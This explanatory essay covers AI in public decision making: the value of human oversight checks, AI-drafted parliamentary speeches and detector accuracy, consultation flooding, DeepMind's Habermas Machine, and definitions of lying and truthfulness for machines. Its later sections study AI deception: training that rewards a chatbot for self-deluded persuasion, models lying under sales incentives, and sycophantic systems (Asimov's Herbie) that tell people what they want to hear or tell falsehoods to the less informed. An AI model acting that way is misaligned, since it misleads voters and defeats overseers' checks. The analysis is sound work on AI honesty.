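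Other evidence points the other way. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. Reviewers may also defer to human experts just as much as to algorithms, so the result doesn't show that they catch errors.

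Deferring to the machine can be sensible for a reviewer. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 cases out of 100. A reviewer who approves everything makes 2 mistakes. A reviewer who intervenes more catches one of the errors but wrongly overturns 3 of the 98 correct decisions, so she ends up with 4 mistakes. If her manager measures her accuracy, she will learn to approve everything. The office then pays for a check that hardly exists, and she takes the blame when an error comes to light. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

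In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He worries that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. He would rather agencies show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

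An agency could test the second point fairly cheaply by slipping 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into a month's work and counting how many the reviewers catch, while making sure that none affects a real person. Catching 17 would show that the human check is worth something, but if reviewers catch only 3, the agency should either stop citing the check as a safeguard or give them more time and information that doesn't come from the machine. Parliaments could run the same test on AI summaries of bills.

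### What parliaments require of members

Most parliamentary rules on AI are advisory. In 2024 the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, with 40 recommendations on topics including ethics, privacy, human oversight and training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines with the same title that December. Its guidelines encourage parliaments to begin with small, low-risk projects and to keep people responsible for decisions that AI supports. Both documents are addressed mainly to parliaments as institutions, and neither can compel a member to disclose that a chatbot wrote her amendment.

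McQue found no binding rules that restrict AI drafting. A disclosure rule might have led Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre to read his bill more carefully, but it would tell them only where the text came from. They would also want to know whether he had checked it, and a rule could require him to tell them.

Older rules about misleading parliament partly address this. Under Britain's Ministerial Code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation, while those who make accidental errors must correct them as soon as they can. A minister who unknowingly repeats an AI tool's false statistic must therefore correct it but would normally keep her job. That seems fair the first time. If she keeps repeating figures from the same tool without checking them, ignorance is a much weaker excuse, and the code doesn't clearly deal with that case.

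The European Union's AI Act contains a binding disclosure rule that may apply to politicians. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to write text informing the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose this. The rule probably covers a legislator's newsletter about a bill, but it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A legislator who reads through her newsletter and publishes it under her own name may therefore not have to disclose that she used AI, although she would find it hard to blame the machine for any mistakes.

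## Public debate: speeches, consultations and mediation by machine

A politician who puts her name to a machine's text still has to defend it to people who disagree with her. In a good debate, those people can examine the reasons offered and question whoever offers them, and there is some chance that someone will change their mind. If an MP claims that heavy sewage fines would bankrupt the local water company, her colleagues can ask for the accounts, ask why shareholders shouldn't pay, and vote differently if she has a good answer.

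Real debates often fall short of this. The Economist complains that British MPs speak to get clips for social media and usually have staff write their speeches. So it is fairer to compare machines with real debates than with ideal ones.

### How much of Parliament's text AI writes

The Economist used Hansard, the official record, to estimate that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates. It ran contributions of more than 100 words through the AI detector Pangram, according to CityNews. More than half of British MPs barely use AI for speeches, while Pangram flagged three-quarters of the past year's contributions by one Conservative, Neil Shastri-Hurst. Pangram rarely flagged speeches by ministers and party leaders, who have better speechwriting teams. It flagged Australian and Canadian MPs' speeches at about triple the British rate.

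A second, much-quoted figure is that 243 of about 4,200 Westminster texts contained AI-assisted content. It comes from *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Edinburgh Napier and Chalmers universities. To build their own detector, they had a chatbot summarise 1,400 British texts from 2014 to 2020, then had language models write new texts from the summaries. Their program then learned a weight for each word and pair of words. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards a machine author and "UK" towards a human one. The program classes a passage as AI-written if its weights add up to zero or more.

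The 4,200 texts that Suvanto and colleagues checked for AI were written statements, which ministers use to put announcements on the record without speaking. Their text therefore came mostly from government departments, whereas The Economist found AI mainly in backbenchers' speeches. LBC's *Concern for accuracy as AI found to be 'used for 5% of Parliament speeches'* wrongly described the statements as speeches, and Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) wrongly called them proposals and motions.

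The two studies also counted different things. The Economist estimated a share of words, while Suvanto and colleagues counted every statement with at least one paragraph that looked machine-written. By that measure, the rate was 15.45% in 2026, but it was only 2.1% when they judged each statement as a whole. The 243 statements, about 5.8% of the total, cover more than five years, including almost two before ChatGPT existed.

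Flagging a whole statement because of a single paragraph produces more false alarms, because a statement with 12 paragraphs gives the detector 12 chances to be wrong. If it misjudges one paragraph in 500, it will wrongly flag about 2.4% of such statements. In 2021, before ChatGPT, it flagged 2.35%, which suggests that around 100 of the 243 could be false alarms. Edinburgh Napier's table of AI-assisted texts also includes 3.5% of the texts from 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year. But false alarms at these rates can't explain a rise to 15%, so the growth is probably real.

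### How far to trust the detectors

Independent tests of Pangram have been favourable. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that, of the tools tested, only Pangram could keep false alarms to one in 200 without losing accuracy. BFI's summary of the same research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that some open-source detectors misclassify up to 78% of human text. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 version of Pangram on 495 human passages and got no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one human passage in 200 would still have about an 8% chance of getting that result, so the test is too small to confirm Pangram's own claim of one error in 24,000.

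Neither test used parliamentary speeches. Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from blogs, reviews, news, novels and résumés, according to Chicago Booth. The Economist's own check is more relevant because it used speeches, and Pangram flagged very few from before ChatGPT's release.

Light editing is a harder problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI lightly edited academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people had certainly written. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions. If the detector treats speeches similarly, some of the words The Economist attributes to AI came from speeches that members drafted themselves and had a chatbot tidy. The estimate is probably better read as the share of words that AI wrote or reworked.

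Detectors also miss disguised text, so a member who wanted to hide her use of AI could probably do so. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every passage that a model wrote from a simple instruction, but missed 10% of those in which the model imitated a particular author. In the experiment on abstracts, the detectors caught less than 4% of the AI text after a program had rewritten it to look human.

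A detector can be accurate enough to estimate a trend but still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. If Pangram checks 10,000 speeches, flags 1,000, and wrongly flags one in every 200 written by humans, about 45 of the 1,000 are false alarms. These errors barely change the estimate, but they could leave dozens of members having to deny something they didn't do. One flagged speech is weak evidence against an MP. If three-quarters of her speeches in a year are flagged, that is much stronger evidence that she uses AI, though it could still mean that she writes everything herself and has AI edit it.

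Looking for suspicious phrases is a worse way to identify AI-written speeches than using a good detector. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out speeches written by ChatGPT because they kept saying "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism (The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*). He may have been right, but members also copy each other's phrases. Suvanto and colleagues say their program combines many small clues. When they replaced several typical AI words in one passage, its score fell from 13.6 to 2.94, but the program still classified it as AI-written.

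### Whether reading out a machine's speech is insincere

In December 2022 the Conservative MP Luke Evans gave the first AI-written speech in the Commons, and perhaps the most openly disclosed. He read out a Churchillian review of the year, then told the House that ChatGPT had written it. The Labour MP Kevin Brennan replied that someone might already have done the same and "not fessed up", according to The Independent's *Tory MP reads out AI-generated speech in Commons ‘first’*.

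Most people don't think a minister is lying when she delivers a speechwriter's words. They expect her to believe what she says and to answer for it, and she can do both without having written it. By this standard, an MP who asks a chatbot for a speech against sewage fines, removes everything she doesn't believe and delivers the rest is as sincere as the minister.

The comparison between a chatbot and a speechwriter is weaker when the member hasn't thought about the text. A good speechwriter first finds out what she thinks, while a chatbot given a one-line instruction may fill the gaps with views she doesn't hold. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the record of two Congresses through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found that AI-written speeches were substantially more socially progressive than the members' own ideology would predict. This is a blogger's analysis, and the difference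 may arise because members use AI more for certain topics. Decker also found that AI use spreads as staff move between offices, so some members may not know that a machine wrote their speech.

Claims about feelings and memories need more care than arguments. The Economist quotes an MP who said, remembering the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, "It was not simply a tattoo; it was a promise". Chatbots overuse this sentence pattern, but that doesn't prove that one wrote the line. An MP who uses a chatbot to express a feeling she really has is telling the truth. If the chatbot made up the feeling, she has told the House something false about herself, as she would have if a human speechwriter had made it up.

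Sarah Hall, a Labour MP and one of the heavier users of AI, says that half an hour saved on a speech is half an hour more for constituents. This is a good defence if she would have spent the time on phrasing, but not if she would have spent it discovering that her argument didn't work. The Economist worries that members who avoid crafting arguments are automating what voters elected them to do.

Commons procedure already provides a fair test of whether a speaker has made an argument her own, because members can ask her to give way and then question her. She passes if she can explain, for example, why the fines she describes would fall on customers. A speaker who can only repeat her text fails, whoever wrote it, because her colleagues can't usefully question her about it. Ministers who read out their officials' text would sometimes fail too.

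People know that ministers have speechwriters, so nobody is deceived, but they don't expect machines to write speeches. Polling for The Economist found that British voters dislike politicians using AI for speeches more than for any other political writing, even condolence notes. A member who knows this and doesn't disclose her use of AI is letting her audience believe something false. Disclosing it, as Evans did, would solve the problem, but Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any text they examined.

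Not every use of AI needs to be announced. A newspaper photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT for feedback on a conference speech, and the chatbot appeared to suggest making it "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that the draft already existed and that Burnham writes most of his own speeches, according to LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI*. The aide could have asked a colleague the same question without attracting attention.

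AI-written speeches could make a chamber worse at debating even if every member were sincere. If 50 members ask similar chatbots for the case against a bill, they may get the same few reasons, leaving the House with less to examine. Training models to sound more authentic wouldn't necessarily help. For *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) trained five models on British parliamentary speeches and scored their output partly on how closely it resembled the average speech from the right party. That is a reasonable test of whether a model sounds like a Labour MP, but debate often depends on a member who says what the rest of her party hasn't.

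### Consultations and the risk of flooding

A consultation lets people who will live under a law give their reasons before ministers settle it. Running the British government's tool Consult on about 50,000 responses about water reform cost £240, or just under half a penny per response, according to government figures reported by Stokel-Walker. This doesn't include the cost of the experts' checks. The government estimates that using Consult widely could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

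Sorting responses into themes can hide the most useful one, which may make a point that nobody else made. Suppose 9,000 people write that water bills are too high, and one engineer writes that the monitors in storm tanks stop recording when they freeze. Consult might correctly file her letter under "monitoring", but a minister who reads only the list of themes would not learn about the fault. Tired officials can miss her point too. But they could have the tool pick out unusual responses as well as common ones, and read the unusual ones in full.

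Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes and sentiments are accurate. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist in Berlin, worries that an outage or a sudden change to a model could affect decisions that depend on it. For example, if a supplier updates its model between two consultations, the themes might change because of the update rather than a shift in public opinion.

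The same technology makes consultations much easier to flood. Campaign groups have long sent thousands of identical letters, which officials can recognise and group together, but a language model can write thousands of different ones. Suppose 10,000 people respond to the water bill, 6,000 in favour of heavier fines and 4,000 against. If someone who opposes the fines submits 5,000 invented letters, each with its own anecdote and spelling mistakes, support appears to fall from 60% to 40%. Stokel-Walker warns that foreign states could do this, and Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, points out that there is already an AI tool for objecting to British planning applications.

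Schmitz proposes limiting each citizen to one submission. If the government checked identities, this would stop one person from sending 5,000 letters, but the check might deter a water company employee who wanted to report something anonymously. The limit wouldn't stop 5,000 people from each pressing a button that writes a letter for them. It isn't clear that it should, since these people do object, and the button may help those who find formal letters difficult.

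Rejecting AI-written responses would probably do more harm than good. The experiment with abstracts suggests that a detector would often flag people who wrote their own letters and had AI correct them, while someone flooding the consultation could disguise the text to avoid detection.

A better defence is to stop treating consultations as votes. If officials look for reasons, 5,000 letters making the same argument add only one argument, and the sender gains very little by repeating it. If ministers want to know how many people support heavier fines, they can commission a representative poll. At Consult's stated price, sorting the 5,000 invented letters would cost £24. An attacker could still send hundreds of different bad arguments or made-up facts, which would take officials significant time to deal with. Limiting each person to one response would help with this, so the two remedies work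 better together.

### The Habermas Machine

People who respond to a consultation don't have to respond to each other. A mediator tries to get them to do so and to find something they can all accept. The best-known machine for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

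1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. The program counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the best-placed drafts. The members rank them for real.
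5. The members write criticisms of the winning statement.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and runs another simulated election. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

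The result depends on how the program counts the rankings. One option is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one. If the seven voters who disagreed about sewage fines had one draft for each option, heavy fines would beat each of the others by four votes to three and win, although three of the voters like that draft least. Under a rule that counted only the most dissatisfied member, light fines would win, because nobody ranks them last. An earlier version of the machine tried a rule of this kind. Tessler and colleagues present the choice of rule as a strength, because organisers can see it and change it. But it also means the organisers decide what counts as "common ground" before anyone has written an opinion.

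*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the original experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents and used a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, now a very old model. Participants rated the machine's statements higher than human mediators' for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% preferred the machine's statement. The machine's speed may matter more than this modest lead, since it took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

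Groups were also less divided afterwards, so some people changed their minds. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more than its share. This is some evidence against the worry that the machine simply favours the majority.

Machine mediation is weaker at letting participants ask questions. Members of a group learn about each other's reasons through the statement, which they can criticise, but they can't ask the person behind an opinion what she meant. They also can't easily find out why the machine rejected the other drafts. Organisers could make this easier by publishing those drafts and by comparing the predicted rankings with the real ones to see whose opinions the machine predicts badly.

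### Critics and later work

Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not think debate should be organised to produce consensus. Optimising for endorsement also favours vague statements. All seven voters might accept "water companies should pay fair penalties", but a minister would still not know what to put in the bill.

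Still, groups sometimes need a shared text, and members can complain in step 5 that a statement is empty. Other tools may be better for understanding a disagreement. Low and colleagues explain that Pol.is, for example, has people vote on each other's short statements and then maps which groups agree on what.

The same review also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the counting method all reflect assumptions about what debate is for. The example of the fines supports this. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such tools take the politics out of political questions and bypass the organisations, such as parties and unions, through which people usually press their demands. This second criticism seems right if a government uses the machine to avoid a fight in parliament, but much less so if a citizens' assembly uses it to write a report that parliament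 then debates.

Revel and Pénigaud want such systems to give a public a picture of itself that it recognises, and to get individuals to reflect on their own views in the light of other people's. They think most existing methods do the first but few do much of the second. The Habermas Machine at least asks people to read and criticise a statement, though fifteen minutes is little time to reconsider a political belief.

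The machine's own developers carried out the main replication, using a demographically representative UK sample. They again found that participants' views moved closer together, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction. The groups may have done so because they all saw the same good arguments, or because one model wrote all the statements and was biased in the same direction each time. An independent replication with several current models would help to distinguish between these explanations.

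Tessler and colleagues hope that machines can ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A society wants many people to take part, count equally and think carefully, but it can rarely have all three at once. A national vote involves little careful thought, for example, while a citizens' assembly includes few people. A machine that can read thousands of opinions removes one limit on how many people can take part. Low and colleagues point out that another limit remains, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion goes on. Their website Habermolt avoids this limit by having AI agents take part for their users. But then a machine also produces the real ranking in step 4, which is the main check on the machine's predictions.

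### The AI penalty

People may prefer a machine's statement and still not want to join a discussion that a machine runs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested this with 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three tasks randomly attributed to AI and three to humans. The researchers then asked how interested respondents would be in taking part, and whether they thought the process would be fair, trustworthy and open to different views.

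People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It was smaller among people who see benefits in AI or tend to think of it as humanlike, and larger among people who worry about its risks.

This doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine results, because the German participants judged a description without seeing any AI output. Some might change their minds after trying the AI. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they try it, so the penalty matters even if the AI is excellent.

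Suppose a town is evenly split between people who trust AI and people who don't, and the council invites everyone to a discussion run by a machine. If 30% of those who trust AI accept and 15% of those who don't, people who distrust AI will make up only a third of the participants. The machine could mediate perfectly and still produce a statement that the town would reject, especially if the question were whether the council should use AI. Checking that the participants match the town in age and education wouldn't reveal the problem, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that this divide doesn't follow the usual demographic ones. The council could ask people about their views on AI when it recruits them and adjust the numbers, or offer a human mediator to anyone who prefers one.

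## Lying, honesty and truthfulness defined for machines

An MP who reads out a speech written by a chatbot is sincere if she believes what she is saying. This test may not work when a voter questions the chatbot directly, because it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything. A rule that AI systems in politics must not lie therefore needs a definition of lying that people can apply to machines.

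### The ordinary notion of a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions. A person lies if she makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it.

A lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is staying with cousins, but the guards search the cemetery and find him there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A minister who repeats a wrong figure in good faith says something false without lying.

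People can also deceive without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Her answer is a misleading truth, a true statement chosen to lead the hearer to a false conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. Some count misleading truths as lies. Others, according to *Lying and Deception*, deny that a liar must intend to deceive. A witness who denies something the whole court has just watched on video may not expect to fool anyone, but most people would still say he is lying. All these definitions depend on what the speaker believes or intends, which makes them hard to apply to a machine.

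These definitions still apply to people who use machines. The encyclopedia points out that a person can lie through something that isn't a person, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine. If a party instructs its chatbot to tell voters something the party knows is false, the party is lying. Cases where nobody gave such an instruction are more difficult.

### Looking for a machine's beliefs

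Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that a repealed Act is still in force. To call this a lie in the ordinary sense, someone would have to show that the chatbot believed the Act had been repealed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect falsehoods that a language model states knowingly, concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and relies on narrower evidence, such as the context of the conversation. If the model had just read a document recording the repeal, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its answer.

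*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives a model a reason to answer falsely on questions it can answer correctly, for example by casting it as a salesperson who must sell a product by any means. If the model then gives wrong answers, they can't be hallucinations. This works because the researchers choose both the question and the incentive. A voter talking to a party's chatbot usually doesn't know what the model can answer correctly or what instructions the party gave it.

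Researchers also disagree about how much of the human notion to keep. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both belief and intention by defining deception as a model's deliberate attempt to make someone believe something the model considers false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tries to avoid assuming that models have beliefs and looks for behaviour that could mislead people, such as biased reasoning or a failure to admit uncertainty. But its definition also mentions "knowingly false information", and it is hard to see how a model could know that something is false without believing anything.

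### Honest, truthful and undeluded

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. In the formulas below, ∀S means "for every statement S" and ⇒ means "implies".

- An honest system states only what it believes: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)).
- A truthful system states only what is true: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)).
- An undeluded system believes only what is true: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S)).

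An honest system states only what it believes, so it will be truthful if all its beliefs are true and will state falsehoods if some are not. A truthful system could in theory state a truth it disbelieves, as Sartre's prisoner did, but only by luck. Evans and colleagues therefore consider a fully truthful system almost guaranteed to be honest. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) draws the same distinction, checking a statement against the speaker's beliefs for honesty and against the world for truth.

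A system that stated and believed nothing would satisfy all three formulas, so developers also have to make systems useful. Nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong, so Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They call it honest only if it never states what it disbelieves, a standard they think may be achievable.

They also redefine a machine's "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This definition doesn't mention belief or intention, but it requires the statement to be false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also requires this, since it treats lies as a subset of untruths. The prisoner's answer would not count as a lie under either definition.

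One way to apply the definition is to ask what the system would have said in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a party's chatbot tells a household that it will gain from a tax bill. A tester changes the household's income so that it would lose, and the answer stays the same. The tester then changes the party's position so that it opposes the bill, and the chatbot now predicts a loss. The answer depends on the party's interests and hardly at all on the facts. If developers keep adjusting a chatbot towards whatever replies win support, they may produce persuasive falsehoods without knowing it.

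### Why honesty isn't enough

Evans and colleagues would rather require truthfulness than honesty, partly because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could build one that nobody can interpret.

It may also be unclear whose beliefs to inspect. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false. A political party might use one model to calculate a bill's effects, another to write messages about them, and a third to talk to voters. If the third model passes on a false figure from the first, it may have stated only what it "believes". Under a truthfulness standard, this would still be a violation if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

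Their most interesting argument is that rewarding honesty can reward self-delusion. Suppose developers train a chatbot by giving it 3 points for persuading a voter that a bill will help him and deducting 5 for stating anything it disbelieves. The bill will in fact hurt him. If the chatbot tells him this, it scores 0. If it persuades him that the bill will help him while believing otherwise, it scores minus 2. But if it comes to believe that the bill will help him, it can persuade him of this and score 3. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it would push the chatbot towards the false belief. A developer could also create such beliefs on purpose, perhaps only for the conversations in which they are useful.

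Better tools for reading a model's internal state would weaken the first argument. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes, small programs trained on a model's internal activity, can catch some deception that the model doesn't put into words. But even a perfect probe would classify a deluded chatbot as honest, because the chatbot believes the false things it says.

Honesty is still useful. Evans and colleagues think tests of honesty could form part of a wider standard, because if a mostly truthful system always states what it believes, its occasional errors are unlikely to have been chosen to do harm. Requiring truthfulness also has a drawback that requiring honesty does not. Someone has to decide what is true, and in politics that is often what the parties are arguing about.

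### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

The simplest rule would be that a machine must state no falsehoods. Evans and colleagues revise this twice.

The people who enforce a rule against false statements won't always know what is false, so the rule has to require machines to avoid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. How much risk is acceptable depends on the subject and on how confidently the machine speaks. A statement that is 60% likely to be true may be acceptable only if the machine adds "probably".

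Secondly, the machine may have had no way to recognise that its statement was likely to be false. It would be unfair to penalise a chatbot for repeating a wrong tax rate from an official website, or for making a mistake on a subject too difficult for any current system. The rule therefore covers only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such.

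A system is compared with other AI systems of its time because a company could otherwise escape the rule by using a weak model. Suppose judges give ten similar chatbots the same details about a household. Nine say the household will lose money or that they don't know, and the tenth says it will gain. The tenth has stated a negligent falsehood, even if it is too crude to have done better. A party also can't excuse its chatbot by withholding the relevant tables, since Evans and colleagues would probably hold an owner responsible for information the system should have had.

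This standard rises as AI improves, because the systems used for comparison get better at recognising falsehoods. A machine can meet it without being able to answer every question, since it can always decline to answer or express uncertainty.

The comparison could fail in an election campaign. If every party's chatbot exaggerates the benefits of its own policies, an exaggeration will look normal. Evans and colleagues foresee this problem and suggest that the judges could build their own system for comparison, though they admit this could be expensive.

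### Four answers to one household

Suppose that under a tax bill, nine households in ten gain £60 a year and one in ten loses £300. The average gain is £24 (0.9 × £60 − 0.1 × £300). One of the losing households asks a machine, "Will we be better off?" The machine has the household's details and could work out the answer.

| Answer | Is it true? | Is it a negligent falsehood? | Is it misleading? |
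|---|---|---|---|
| "You will gain." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The average household gains £24." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Silence | It states nothing | No | Usually not |
| "You will lose £300, though nine in ten households gain £60." | Yes | No | No |

The table omits "honest" because every answer except silence is honest only if the machine believes it. A machine that mistakenly believed "You will gain" could say it honestly. The answer would still be a lie under Evans and colleagues' definition if training selected it because it wins votes, but not if it resulted from an arithmetic error.

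The first answer is harder to judge if the machine doesn't have the household's details. The machine then has only the 90% chance that any household will gain, so "You will probably gain" would be fair, but "You will gain" would be too certain. Yet a machine that told every household "You will gain" would be right nine times out of ten, so it would do well on a test of average accuracy while misinforming every household that the bill hurts.

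The second answer is a misleading truth, like Mary's. The household asked about itself and will probably take the reply as a yes. Evans and colleagues would like machines to avoid misleading truths too. They call a machine "broadly truthful" if it does so and is also clear and open about what it doesn't know. They don't base their main standard on broad truthfulness because they think it is too vague to enforce fairly.

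Some statements are true on one reading and false on another. "The average household gains £60" is true if "average" means typical but false if it refers to the mean. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading for accuracy and weighting each score by how likely listeners are to take the statement that way. If 70% of listeners would think of the mean, the statement scores 0.3 out of 1, and judges could treat it as a falsehood.

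A machine may normally stay silent, because Evans and colleagues would almost never require it to give out information. But silence can amount to a statement if people have agreed what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a prospective juror in California who stayed silent and didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as answering no, and found him guilty of perjury. If a chatbot has told a household "I'll warn you if you stand to lose", its later silence amounts to saying that the household won't lose.

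### Asking a second question

A household that hears about the average can ask, "Are we one of the households that gain?" The machine can then no longer rely on a misleading truth. It has to answer correctly, state a negligent falsehood or refuse to reply. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification", because a standard that covers only falsehoods also helps users detect misleading truths.

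Users who don't know what is missing can ask more general questions. Evans and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind, or whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the conversation misleading. Follow-up questions can also reveal honest mistakes, because a machine that got one answer wrong may get related ones right and so contradict itself.

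This only works if the household is suspicious enough to ask, and it doesn't work for a leaflet or a recorded speech. A machine can also reply "I don't know", which is a claim about the machine itself and hard to check. Evans and colleagues hope refusing to answer would look suspicious enough to discourage the practice. This may be optimistic in politics, where voters are used to politicians avoiding questions.

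### A robot that may have deceived by an act

Two stories in Isaac Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950) are good tests of these definitions. The robots in them must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

In "Evidence", a lawyer called Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, and an opponent claims that he is a robot. At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, since a robot couldn't. Byerley knocks him down. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. Calvin later points out to him that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was "merely another robot", and the story never reveals whether Byerley is a robot.

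If Byerley was a robot and staged the punch, he deceived the voters about the main issue of the campaign. But a punch isn't a statement, so none of the definitions above counts it as lying, dishonesty or untruthfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise doesn't count it as lying when an unmarried woman wears a wedding ring. Byerley calls the accusation ridiculous, but he never says outright that he is human. His clearest falsehood would be telling Calvin, after the election, that he hit a man.

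Byerley's staff did worse. He admits that they spread the idea that he was unable to hit anyone, and that not hitting someone who provoked him would prove he was a robot. The second claim is false whether or not Byerley is a robot because, as Calvin explained earlier, a very good man might behave exactly like one. A standard that covered only a machine's own statements would miss false claims that people make on its behalf.

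If Calvin believed her verdict, it was honest, though perhaps false. It was negligent if an expert should have thought of a second robot before speaking to the press.

A reporter could have asked Byerley whether the man he hit was a robot. If Byerley were a truthful robot, he would have had to admit it or refuse to answer, and a refusal might have undone the effect of the punch. But nobody asked. A political machine that can act as well as speak would therefore need a separate rule against deceptive acts.

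### A robot that says what people want to hear

In "Liar!", first published in 1941, a robot called Herbie can read minds. He tells Calvin that a colleague she loves is in love with her. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Neither claim is true. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so the First Law drives him to tell people whatever they hope to hear.

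Herbie's false statements are lies in the ordinary sense, since he knows the truth from reading people's minds and wants them to believe otherwise. They are less clearly lies in Evans and colleagues' sense, because he chooses them for his hearers' benefit and not his own. He does avoid breaking the First Law, but calling that a benefit to him seems strained. The statements clearly violate the negligent-falsehood standard, under which motive is irrelevant, because they are false and he can tell that they are.

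This advantage is important because chatbots tend to agree with their users, as Monique Priestley warned, and may tell well-meant falsehoods more often than selfish ones. A chatbot might tell a legislator that her bill will clean up a river, as she hopes, and tell an opponent of the bill that it won't.

Lanning and Bogert discover the problem when they question Herbie together. Any answer would hurt one of them, so he says nothing. Private conversations make contradictory answers harder to notice. Evans and colleagues warn that a machine could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to those who could expose it. To detect this, users with different views and levels of knowledge would have to ask it the same question and compare the answers.

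### Forecasts, promises and value judgements

A forecast can turn out wrong without negligence. If a machine gives a water bill a 70% chance of halving sewage discharges and the bill does not, that alone is weak evidence against the machine. Evans and colleagues would have the judges compare the forecast with their own best estimate and consider what information was available to the machine at the time.

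Judges could also check whether a machine is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. But a calibrated machine can still mislead people. In the tax example, a machine that told every household it had a 90% chance of gaining would be calibrated. But if it had each household's details and could have told a tenth of them that they would lose, giving those households the 90% figure would be a negligent falsehood.

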